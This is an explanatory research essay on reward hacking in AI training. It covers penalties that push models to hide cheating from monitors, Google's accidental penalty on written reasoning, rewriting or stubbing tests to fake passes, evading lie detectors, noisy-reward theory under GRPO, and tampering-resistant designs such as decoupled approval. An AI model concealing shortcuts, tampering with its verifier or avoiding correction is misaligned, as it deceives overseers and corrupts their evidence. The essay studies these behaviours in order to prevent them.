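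The low cost of cheating may be the most important assumption. If an AI's existing dispositions discouraged cheating as much as a cost of 0.5 would, detecting 48% of concealed cheating would be enough to end it on impossible tasks. The model also predicts the eventual result of training, and a run may stop long before reaching it. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates if it started at a frequency of 1%, but 18,450 if it started at 0.1%. In seven of the twenty runs that started at 0.1%, it hadn't taken over after 20,000 updates.

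Experiments on language models have had mixed results. Hochberg cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who penalised models for responses that a lie detector flagged. With a less accurate detector, the models evaded it and were deceptive in more than 85% of their responses. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, they responded honestly. In an Anthropic experiment, penalising reward hacks during training prevented both the hacking and its spread to other misbehaviour, but those hacks were easy to detect.

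Hochberg's own analysis of published training runs is also more encouraging than the theory. The runs come from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which researchers rewarded models for passing a visible coding test, withheld other tests, and penalized the models when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. A model that passes the visible test much more often than it passes all the tests has probably learned to satisfy the visible one without solving the problem. The gap between these two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 72% of runs without a penalty (21 of 29), and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty rose through three levels.

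These runs don't directly test the conditions for concealment, because nobody measured the costs or the probabilities of detection. A small difference can also mean that a model failed both sets of tests. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that penalties only make models hide their cheating, because the held-back tests measured the work itself and didn't affect the penalty.

### Google's accidental penalty

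*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This reasoning is the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of cheating. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

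Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, as measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them. Google found that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. The 61% fall was in the use of certain words, and one shortcut can involve many of them or none, so the two percentages don't show that the penalty reduced the number of shortcuts.

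The penalty seems to have reduced discussion of hacking, since mentions of it stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. There is less reason to think the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models more likely to exploit flaws anyway.

The accident is good evidence that a penalty can reduce how often a monitor detects the behaviour it targets without reducing the behaviour itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether penalties deter shortcuts in general. This penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by writing something different, and presumably gave up almost nothing by doing so (in Hochberg's terms, s was close to zero). A penalty based on independently examining the finished work might have had a different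 effect. Google also didn't vary the size of the penalty or the probability of detection, which a test of the deterrence formula would require.

Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy for a similar reason. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged for attempts that its misalignment monitors flag, and keeps those attempts in the training data. This keeps the monitors useful, but nothing deters the flagged behaviour unless the developer does something else about it.

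### Paying for honest reports

A developer can avoid the problem by withdrawing the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for example by fixing the flaw that the cheating exploits. In Hochberg's example, overt cheating then earns −0.01 and concealed cheating −0.03, so neither is better than giving up, and concealment has no benefit. But cheating loses so little reward that attempts to cheat die out slowly. The developer also has to find the flaws first, and is most likely to find the ones that its monitor can detect.

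Another option is to keep the penalty but give the agent an honest way to earn something on impossible tasks. Suppose the developer pays R for a report that a task can't be solved, checks a share a of the reports, and pays nothing for those that turn out to be false. Reporting is better than concealed cheating when

R × [1 − a(1 − w)] > 1 − d − c − s

On a task that the agent knows is impossible, the left-hand side is R, so R has to exceed 0.87 in the example. An agent that admits defeat must therefore receive nearly as much reward as one that solves the problem. The agent may then admit defeat on problems it could have solved. If R is 1, falsely reporting defeat earns 1 − a, while honest work earns 0.95, so the developer has to check more than 5% of reports to discourage false ones.

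Uncertainty makes the right number of checks hard to find. If the developer checks 20% of reports, the agent still conceals its cheating when it thinks there is an 8% to 35% chance that the task is impossible, because it might lose the payment if it reports the task and is honestly mistaken. Checking only 14% ends the concealed cheating, but the agent then reports every task that it thinks is more than 8% likely to be impossible. In one set of simulations, where the agent had a fairly informative but noisy clue about each task, it reported 43% of the solvable tasks as impossible. The ideal level of checking also depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer doesn't know.

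The timing of the reward for reports can matter as much as its size. Hochberg trained each network on both solvable and impossible tasks, introducing the reward for reports at the same time as the penalty. After 8,000 updates, 50 of 100 networks were still concealing their cheating on impossible tasks, although reporting would have earned them more. Training on solvable tasks, where a report is false and earns less than honest work, probably discouraged reporting on both kinds of task, so concealed cheating became established before the networks had tried enough reports to learn their value. When the reward for reports was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 networks learned to report.

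OpenAI is adopting a version of this approach. According to Hochberg, its expanded graders also give credit to a model that recognises when a task is broken, asks what the task means or stops without causing harm. This seems needed, because 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model before July, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

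### A right of appeal

A proposal from August 2026 would let the agent contest the task as well as report it. The agent could pause at any point and appeal to a separate judge on the grounds that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the verifier is wrong. If the judge agreed that the task was impossible, the developer would reset the attempt instead of recording a failure. One argument for appeals is that an agent with an impossible task and no way to object can earn reward only by cheating. Appeals would also help developers find broken tasks, which teach a model nothing useful.

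False appeals are the main difficulty. An agent might invent faults to avoid hard work, or honestly mistake a difficult task for an impossible one. The proposal would therefore require evidence that is easy to check. For example, an agent that claims a file is missing would have to show where it looked, and one that finds the instructions ambiguous would have to ask the specific question it needs answered to continue. Inexpensive judges would settle the obvious cases and pass the difficult ones to more capable judges, and a human would decide any that remained unresolved.

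The agent would also have to state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and its reward for the appeal would depend on the accuracy of that forecast. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. If an appeal has a 20% chance of success, an agent that claims to be certain of winning has an expected score of 0.8, while one that says 20% has an expected score of 0.16. Exaggerating would therefore reduce the agent's expected reward.

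However, an agent can forecast accurately and still file pointless appeals. If it files a hopeless appeal and gives it no chance of success, it gets a perfect Brier score when the judge rejects the appeal. The agent gains nothing on the task itself, but it wastes the judge's time and may be rewarded for its forecast. To prevent this, the developer would need to deduct some reward for each appeal or not reward easy forecasts.

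An agent could also appeal too rarely if a failed appeal hurts its score and staying silent doesn't. To counter this, the developer would sometimes force the agent to state how likely an appeal was to succeed, and penalise it if it gave a high probability but hadn't appealed. The developer would also include some tasks known to be impossible and penalise the agent for not objecting to them.

Hochberg's model suggests that the developer would also have to reward successful appeals. If a successful appeal merely cancels the task, the agent earns nothing for the task, while concealed cheating still earns 0.87, so an agent that chooses by expected reward would keep cheating. But rewarding appeals would make the judge's decision another measured outcome that the agent could gain by manipulating.

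## Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

A planner that knows the odds can ignore added noise, because it affects every option equally. A policy in training has to learn the odds from a limited number of scored attempts, and noise slows this learning because it can give a good attempt a low score. Noise can also change which behaviour the policy ends up learning, but only under some training algorithms and with some kinds of error.

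### How an update uses the reward

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy gradient*. For each scored attempt, the training algorithm changes the network's weights by

learning rate × advantage × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here π(attempt) is the probability the policy gave to the attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The *advantage* is how much better the attempt scored than some benchmark. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

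A common algorithm for tasks with an automatic verifier is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each prompt several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A forged pass gets the same advantage as a real one in the same group.

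### Speed and direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does when the verifier makes random mistakes. They summarise the verifier's quality in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then p changes at the rate

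dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, and there is no systematic change when it is zero. Noise that shrinks J without changing its sign slows training but doesn't change the end result. According to Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

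They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each attempt with tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, with eight attempts per prompt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
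|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

*Results from Rad and colleagues, averaged over five runs.*

As the theory predicts, accuracy rose under every positive J, hardly moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1. Some of the collapse may have another cause, because answers that ran over the length limit automatically earned nothing. The experiment provides less evidence about final accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues don't claim to have shown that they would have caught up.

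The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones rewards most answers, so σ is large and the few right answers stand out less. With 12.8% of answers right, the formula gives an initial speed more than twice as high for the verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers.

In other experiments, some models tolerated more random errors and others tolerated fewer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.85% to 72.02%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. The formula treats each prompt as a choice among a few kinds of answer and assumes small, well-averaged updates, so it can miss some of the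 ways real training runs fail.

### What this implies for tampering

Rad and colleagues' model had no opportunity to tamper with its reward. The following is an inference from their equation, with honest attempts in place of right answers and tampered attempts in place of wrong ones.

Suppose that the verifier accepts 60% of honest attempts, because the tasks are hard, and 95% of tampered ones. The gap between these rates, which replaces J here, is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, so tampering spreads. If the developer flips 20% of verdicts at random, the verifier accepts 56% of honest attempts and 77% of tampered ones. The gap shrinks to −0.21, and tampering still spreads, but more slowly. In general, flipping a share f of the verdicts multiplies the gap by 1 − 2f. The gap disappears only at f = 0.5, where the reward contains no information.

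As with a planner, the noise has to come after the agent's last chance to interfere. If tampering overwrites the final verdict, the flips don't affect it. The verifier then accepts 56% of honest attempts but still 95% of tampered ones, and the gap widens to −0.39.

The gap would also close by itself if the model learned to pass more than 95% of the tasks honestly. Noise does little to help this happen before the model learns to tamper, because it slows honest learning too. If the verifier would otherwise accept every correct solution and no failed one, then with 20% of verdicts flipped it accepts 80% of correct solutions, 77% of tampered attempts and 20% of failures. The differences between these rates are all 0.6 times what they were without noise, so honest skill and tampering still develop at about the same speeds relative to each other.

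Slowing the growth of tampering can be enough to stop it from taking over if the training run is short. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a rare behaviour grows in proportion to the square of its probability, because the model seldom samples the behaviour and because each update barely changes a tiny probability. So if tampering starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, reaching 1 in 100 takes about nine-tenths of the time needed to reach one half. In the example, flipping 20% of verdicts slows this early growth to 59% of its original speed. Tampering that would have taken over after 1,000 updates then needs about 1,700, so a run of 1,200 updates ends before it takes over. The benefit disappears if the developer notices that the model is learning slowly and trains it for longer.

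Very rare tampering may never start to spread. Two passes through Rad and colleagues' problems produce about 164,000 attempts. A trick that the model would try once in a million attempts has an 85% chance of never appearing among them, in which case GRPO can't reinforce it under any reward rule. A trick that the model would try once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 16 times. Noise might then make a difference by chance, because it would lower the probability that the verifier rewards the first tampered attempt from 95% to 77%.

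### Why flattening may do nothing

GRPO cancels the effect of flattening the rewards because it divides by their standard deviation. If the developer halves all the rewards, the gap between any two attempts and the standard deviation both halve, so every advantage stays the same. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the rewards are tiny too.) Additive noise leaves the average gap unchanged but raises the standard deviation, so the average gap in advantage shrinks.

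| Change to the reward | Lead of tampering | Standard deviation | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| All rewards halved | 0.175 | 0.245 | 0.71 |
| 20% of verdicts flipped | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 added | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.31 |

*Illustrative figures for the earlier example, while tampering is still rare. Small groups of attempts would vary around them.*

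A risk-neutral planner with a fixed disutility for tampering responds to a lower β and ignores additive noise, while the reverse holds under GRPO. If a developer halves the reward under GRPO and the tampering rate doesn't change, the developer has learned nothing about how the model responds to incentives.

Gupta and Joshi mention a version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this version, halving the rewards halves every advantage, which is equivalent to halving the learning rate. This may have little effect, because the widely used optimiser Adam scales its steps according to the size of recent updates and so undoes most of a uniform change.

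Dividing all the rewards by a common number undoes the flattening unless part of the reward, such as a penalty for detected tampering, keeps its full size. The flattening then changes the ratio of the penalty to the reward for passing, and the division can't restore it.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Flattening has a lasting effect when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually a weight, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training with this penalty ends up multiplying the odds of tampering by e^(βΔ/τ), where Δ is how much higher tampering scores than the alternative. Halving β can therefore cut tampering sharply, but it suppresses rare honest improvements just as strongly.

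The formula has a different consequence when a forged pass competes with a real one. Both earn the same reward, so the odds between them never change, whatever β is. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe training of this kind as a filter, which lets through the answers that the verifier accepts without altering their proportions. What the filter produces depends on how hard the task is:

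| β | Moderate task: correct / tampered | Hard task: correct / tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% / 1% | 0.1% / 1% |
| 0.2 | 63% / 3% | 0.7% / 7% |
| 0.5 | 93% / 5% | 6% / 57% |
| 1 | 95% / 5% | 9% / 91% |

*Illustrative figures with τ = 0.1. The remaining attempts fail.*

On the moderate task, full-strength training raises tampering from 1% to 5%, and flattening barely reduces it until β is low enough to lower accuracy considerably. On the hard task, tampering becomes dominant at full strength because the model started with ten tampered passes for every honest one. Flattening to β = 0.2 limits tampering to 7%, but the model then solves less than 1% of the tasks.

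This method of control doesn't work with GRPO either. GRPO normally divides the rewards by their standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty, so lowering β doesn't change the balance between them. The developer has to raise τ instead.

But noise can affect the final outcome when there is a penalty. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, rather than at all right or all wrong. In the tampering example, with τ at 0.1 and without GRPO's division, a lead of 0.35 multiplies the odds of tampering by 33, and a lead of 0.21 multiplies them by 8. Gupta and Joshi use the same point to explain a study in which random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a penalty and a fixed training budget, so more noise could worsen the result as well as delay it.

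### Rewards that are all noise

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Changing the probability of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still produced gains of 15 to 20 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

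Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change an answer's probability. With random rewards, the average advantage is zero, so the updates should cancel out, but clipping favours answers that were already likely. This model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, and although it couldn't run the code, answers containing it tended to be better. Under random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. When the researchers removed clipping, the model no longer improved reliably, and some runs got better or worse by chance.

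Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to test problems in Qwen's original training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also describe a third view, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards can help strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likens clipped training on random rewards to a process that mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the maths problems with strings of random tokens and finds that results differ sharply depending on whether the prompt also includes an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can apparently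 draw out a useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

On all of these accounts, training on noise can strengthen what a model already tends to do. None of the studies gave the model a way to tamper, but heavy reward noise meant to deter tampering might instead strengthen the habit in a model that already tampers often. Rad and colleagues' run with a J of zero is mildly reassuring, since accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

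### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the random verifier errors discussed so far with *systematic* errors, which depend on the question or on what the model writes. If a verifier accepts every answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to use that word, whereas accepting one wrong answer in five at random gives it no pattern to learn. Successful tampering produces a systematic error in this sense, because the agent's own action causes the false pass.

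Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then introduced one kind of verifier error at a time.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejections of right answers did too, because the models learned to avoid the rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the language-identification software to misidentify the language.

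Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost every attempt earned the same reward and learning stalled. Rewarding any answer that contained "Certainly" also made learning level off early, and rewarding any that contained "python" destroyed the models' ability to do the task. Gupta and Joshi quote accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

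A model could write "Certainly!" and then do the sum properly, but to use "python", the models wrote imitation code and invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a *conditional advantage*, which is how far above or below average an accurate verifier scores answers containing the trigger. Triggers that were common from the start led to collapse if they went with bad answers and to a plateau if they went with good ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers usually died out, because honest work earned more reward before the model had learned to exploit them.

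The overall error rate was a poor guide to harm. Accepting near misses on only one side, either too high or too low, produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both, but did more harm, pushing the models consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using an accurate verifier for some of the training steps. When performance would otherwise have plateaued, using it for one step in ten was enough that improvement was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Rare checks may therefore protect performance without ending the exploit, and an agent that can both do the task and forge the result might learn to do both.

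### What the verifier's own record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when reward rises while correctness falls in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against an automatic verifier. They assume the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of all answers that are right is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 36%.

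They find that two forces determine whether q grows or shrinks. The first always favours accepted errors, and it strengthens as their share of accepted answers grows, because they contribute to each update in proportion to that share. The second depends on the model. The weight changes that raise the probability of right answers relative to rejected ones may also raise or lower the probability of accepted errors relative to right answers. For q to shrink, the second force must oppose the first strongly enough.

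Moya and colleagues then prove that nobody can reliably correct this using the verifier's feedback alone. Two worlds can have the same verifier but differ in which accepted answers are correct. Training produces the same rewards and updates in both, so a correction that suppresses the errors in one world suppresses right answers in the other. No correction can therefore guarantee that, in every such world, it will reduce errors without losing right answers. Random flips add no information about which answers are correct, so by the same reasoning they can't separate errors from right answers either.

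The proof applies to someone who knows only which answers the verifier accepted. Developers often know more, such as that editing a test file is never a legitimate solution. Moya and colleagues propose adding such knowledge by auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness and adjusting the updates accordingly. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. The audits work by supplying new information and do not require loosening the link between the verifier's verdict and the reward.

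### Inherited or amplified

Experiments with flawed verifiers have led to seemingly opposite conclusions. In some, training only preserves mistakes the model was already making, while in others it turns a rare exploit into the model's main behaviour.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found preservation. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems, in two versions that differed only in their tests. The first used the original tests, about three per problem, which let some wrong programs pass. The second used about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 updates per run, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

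The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems graded with the extra tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 48% to be actually wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. Untrained models made the same kinds of mistake, and a targeted search found no sign of deliberate exploits.

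The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain this. When a wrong program and a right one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour either. Only groups in which every passing program was wrong pushed the model purely towards wrong code, and these were about 12% of the groups with any passes.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found amplification in models that could tamper. Each task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it could earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and didn't use the result in training.

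Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, two learned to cheat and the rest got better at the task. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including cheats, which made up about 1.2%. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% of attempts, and their real performance fell. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero.

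How the models cheated depended on how they had learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, rewrote the test nearly every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its own way to cheat, changed the target to one it could reach.

How often a model cheats at the start explains part of the disagreement. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, a larger share of cheats made three small models start cheating earlier, and two of them also cheated more in the end. This would be expected if a rare behaviour grows slowly until the model samples it often enough. How much honest reward is available also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model that could overwrite its evaluator tried to cheat, failed and gave up for a while. It later succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time.

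Li and colleagues propose another reason, the number of tasks the same exploit works on. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others many or all problems shared one. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run.

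Before training, 12.8% of the answers that the verifier accepted were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16.0%, but results varied widely, and it fell in five of the ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose in all ten, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

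This is because one network answers all the problems. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to. Roughly, a shared wrong answer becomes more common if the fraction of problems where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. (The exact condition weights each problem by how often the model gives the answer there and by how strongly the problems affect each other.) This resembles the earlier comparison between a trick that passes 95% of the time and honest work that passes 60% of the time.

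Each of Zhang's wrong programs exploited a gap in the tests for one problem, while a rewritten test in Countdown-Code passes on every problem. Li and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and their model is far smaller than any that developers use. If their explanation holds for larger models, tampering is more likely to spread than most verifier errors, because a stub that reports success for every program works on every task. Which flaws a developer fixes first would also matter. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

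## Removing the agent's influence over its feedback

An alternative to loosening the link is to try to stop the agent from influencing how its actions are evaluated, so that tampering no longer raises the reward for tampering. When this works, the size of the false score the agent could produce doesn't matter, whereas flattening fails once that score is large enough.

### Paths from an action to its reward

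Everitt and colleagues analyse this with *causal influence diagrams*, which use arrows from causes to effects to show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. Lowering β weakens the influence along a path, but the path disappears only when β is zero.

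Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. The reward is

diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area + rock weight × rocks in the goal area

The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two tiles on the grid hold the weights, and the agent flips a weight between +1 and −1 by stepping on its tile. By mistake, the weights start out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, but they change to the intended values if the agent visits the user, who stands on another tile.

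The agent's actions can affect its reward along two paths:

- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → weights → reward

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it uses both. It sets both weights to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. One rock and one diamond in the goal area are now worth 2, rather than 0 under the intended weights. If the weights were ±0.5 instead of ±1, the same tampering would raise the reward from 0 to 1, and the agent would still do it.

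A *current-reward-function agent* doesn't gain from changing the weights. It predicts where each plan would leave the rocks and diamonds, and scores that prediction with its current weights. Stepping on a weight tile changes the later weights but not the plan's score, so the second path no longer leads to anything the agent is maximising.

However, the agent's later decisions will depend on the later weights, which matters if the agent considers this when planning. An agent that currently values rocks can predict that it would start removing them after a visit to the user. It therefore avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, so the designer's mistake is never corrected. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent behaves better if it plans as though its present weights will guide all its later actions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the weight tiles, and it ends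 up gathering diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### What a fixed reward function leaves open

Designers often train the reward function on human feedback, and an agent may have a reason to interfere with that training. The agent that avoids the user is a simple case. A real system might instead influence the people who give the feedback, or replace an update from its manufacturer with one of its own. One remedy is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about the user's preferences, which it can't change. It then has no reason to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues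 warn that an agent might still forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

Even an agent with no incentive to change its reward function can deceive it. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on the agent's camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead can remove the incentive to do this, because the agent knows that the pictures are fake. This requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly. None of these designs helps if the reward function rewards the wrong thing.

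They also assume a planner. In policy-gradient training, removing the incentive requires a change to how the feedback is collected.

### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a change. The agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Because each rating already accounts for those consequences, training uses only the rating for the current step.

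An obvious way to protect the ratings would be to have the agent propose each action and wait for a rating before acting. The action couldn't corrupt its own rating, but somebody would have to approve every step in real time. *Decoupled approval* gets a similar benefit without the wait. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. Call them the action *a* and the query *k*.
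3. It carries out *a*, and the supervisor rates *k*.
4. If *a* tampered with the feedback, the agent receives a corrupted rating of *k*.
5. The training algorithm makes *k* more or less likely, according to the rating received.

Let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest rating and c the amount that tampering adds to it. The average update to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)]

where E means the average and ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since c depends on a, and a and k are independent, this splits into

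E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor is the sum of π(k) × ∇ log π(k) over all actions. This is the change in their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The corruption therefore cancels out, leaving the update that honest ratings would have produced. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent took, so k and a are the same. The average then doesn't split into separate factors, because c is large exactly when the update is about tampering.

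The cancellation happens only on average. A single update can still be badly wrong, because a large c strengthens whichever action was queried. Decoupling thus turns a consistent push towards tampering into noise, which mostly slows training.

### When the corruption depends on the question

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. This matters, for example, when an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0, and currently tampers 20% of the time.

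| Effect of tampering on the rating | Average rating of working | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Adds 10, without decoupling | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Adds 10 to every rating | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1.0 | 2.0 |

*Illustrative figures. The last three rows use decoupled approval.*

With decoupling, adding 10 to every rating leaves working exactly 1 point ahead. Replacing every rating with 10 breaks the assumption, but only shrinks the lead to 0.8, because the tampered ratings carry no information. (If the agent always tampered, no information would be left and it would learn nothing.)

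The incentive to tamper returns in the last row. An assistant might create this case by persuading its supervisor that persuasion is good, which would raise the ratings of persuasion but not of other actions. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating of tampering is 10p. Tampering spreads when 10p exceeds 1, that is, when the agent already tampers more than 10% of the time. If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.1%, so the size of the possible gain matters again, as it does with flattening.

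Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest that decoupling may still work when actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough, which fits this example.

Decoupling is also hard to apply to a coding agent whose reward comes from tests. A supervisor can rate a proposed action without carrying it out, but the tests have to run the proposed code. If that code interferes with the tests, it corrupts its own evaluation, even if the agent took a different action.

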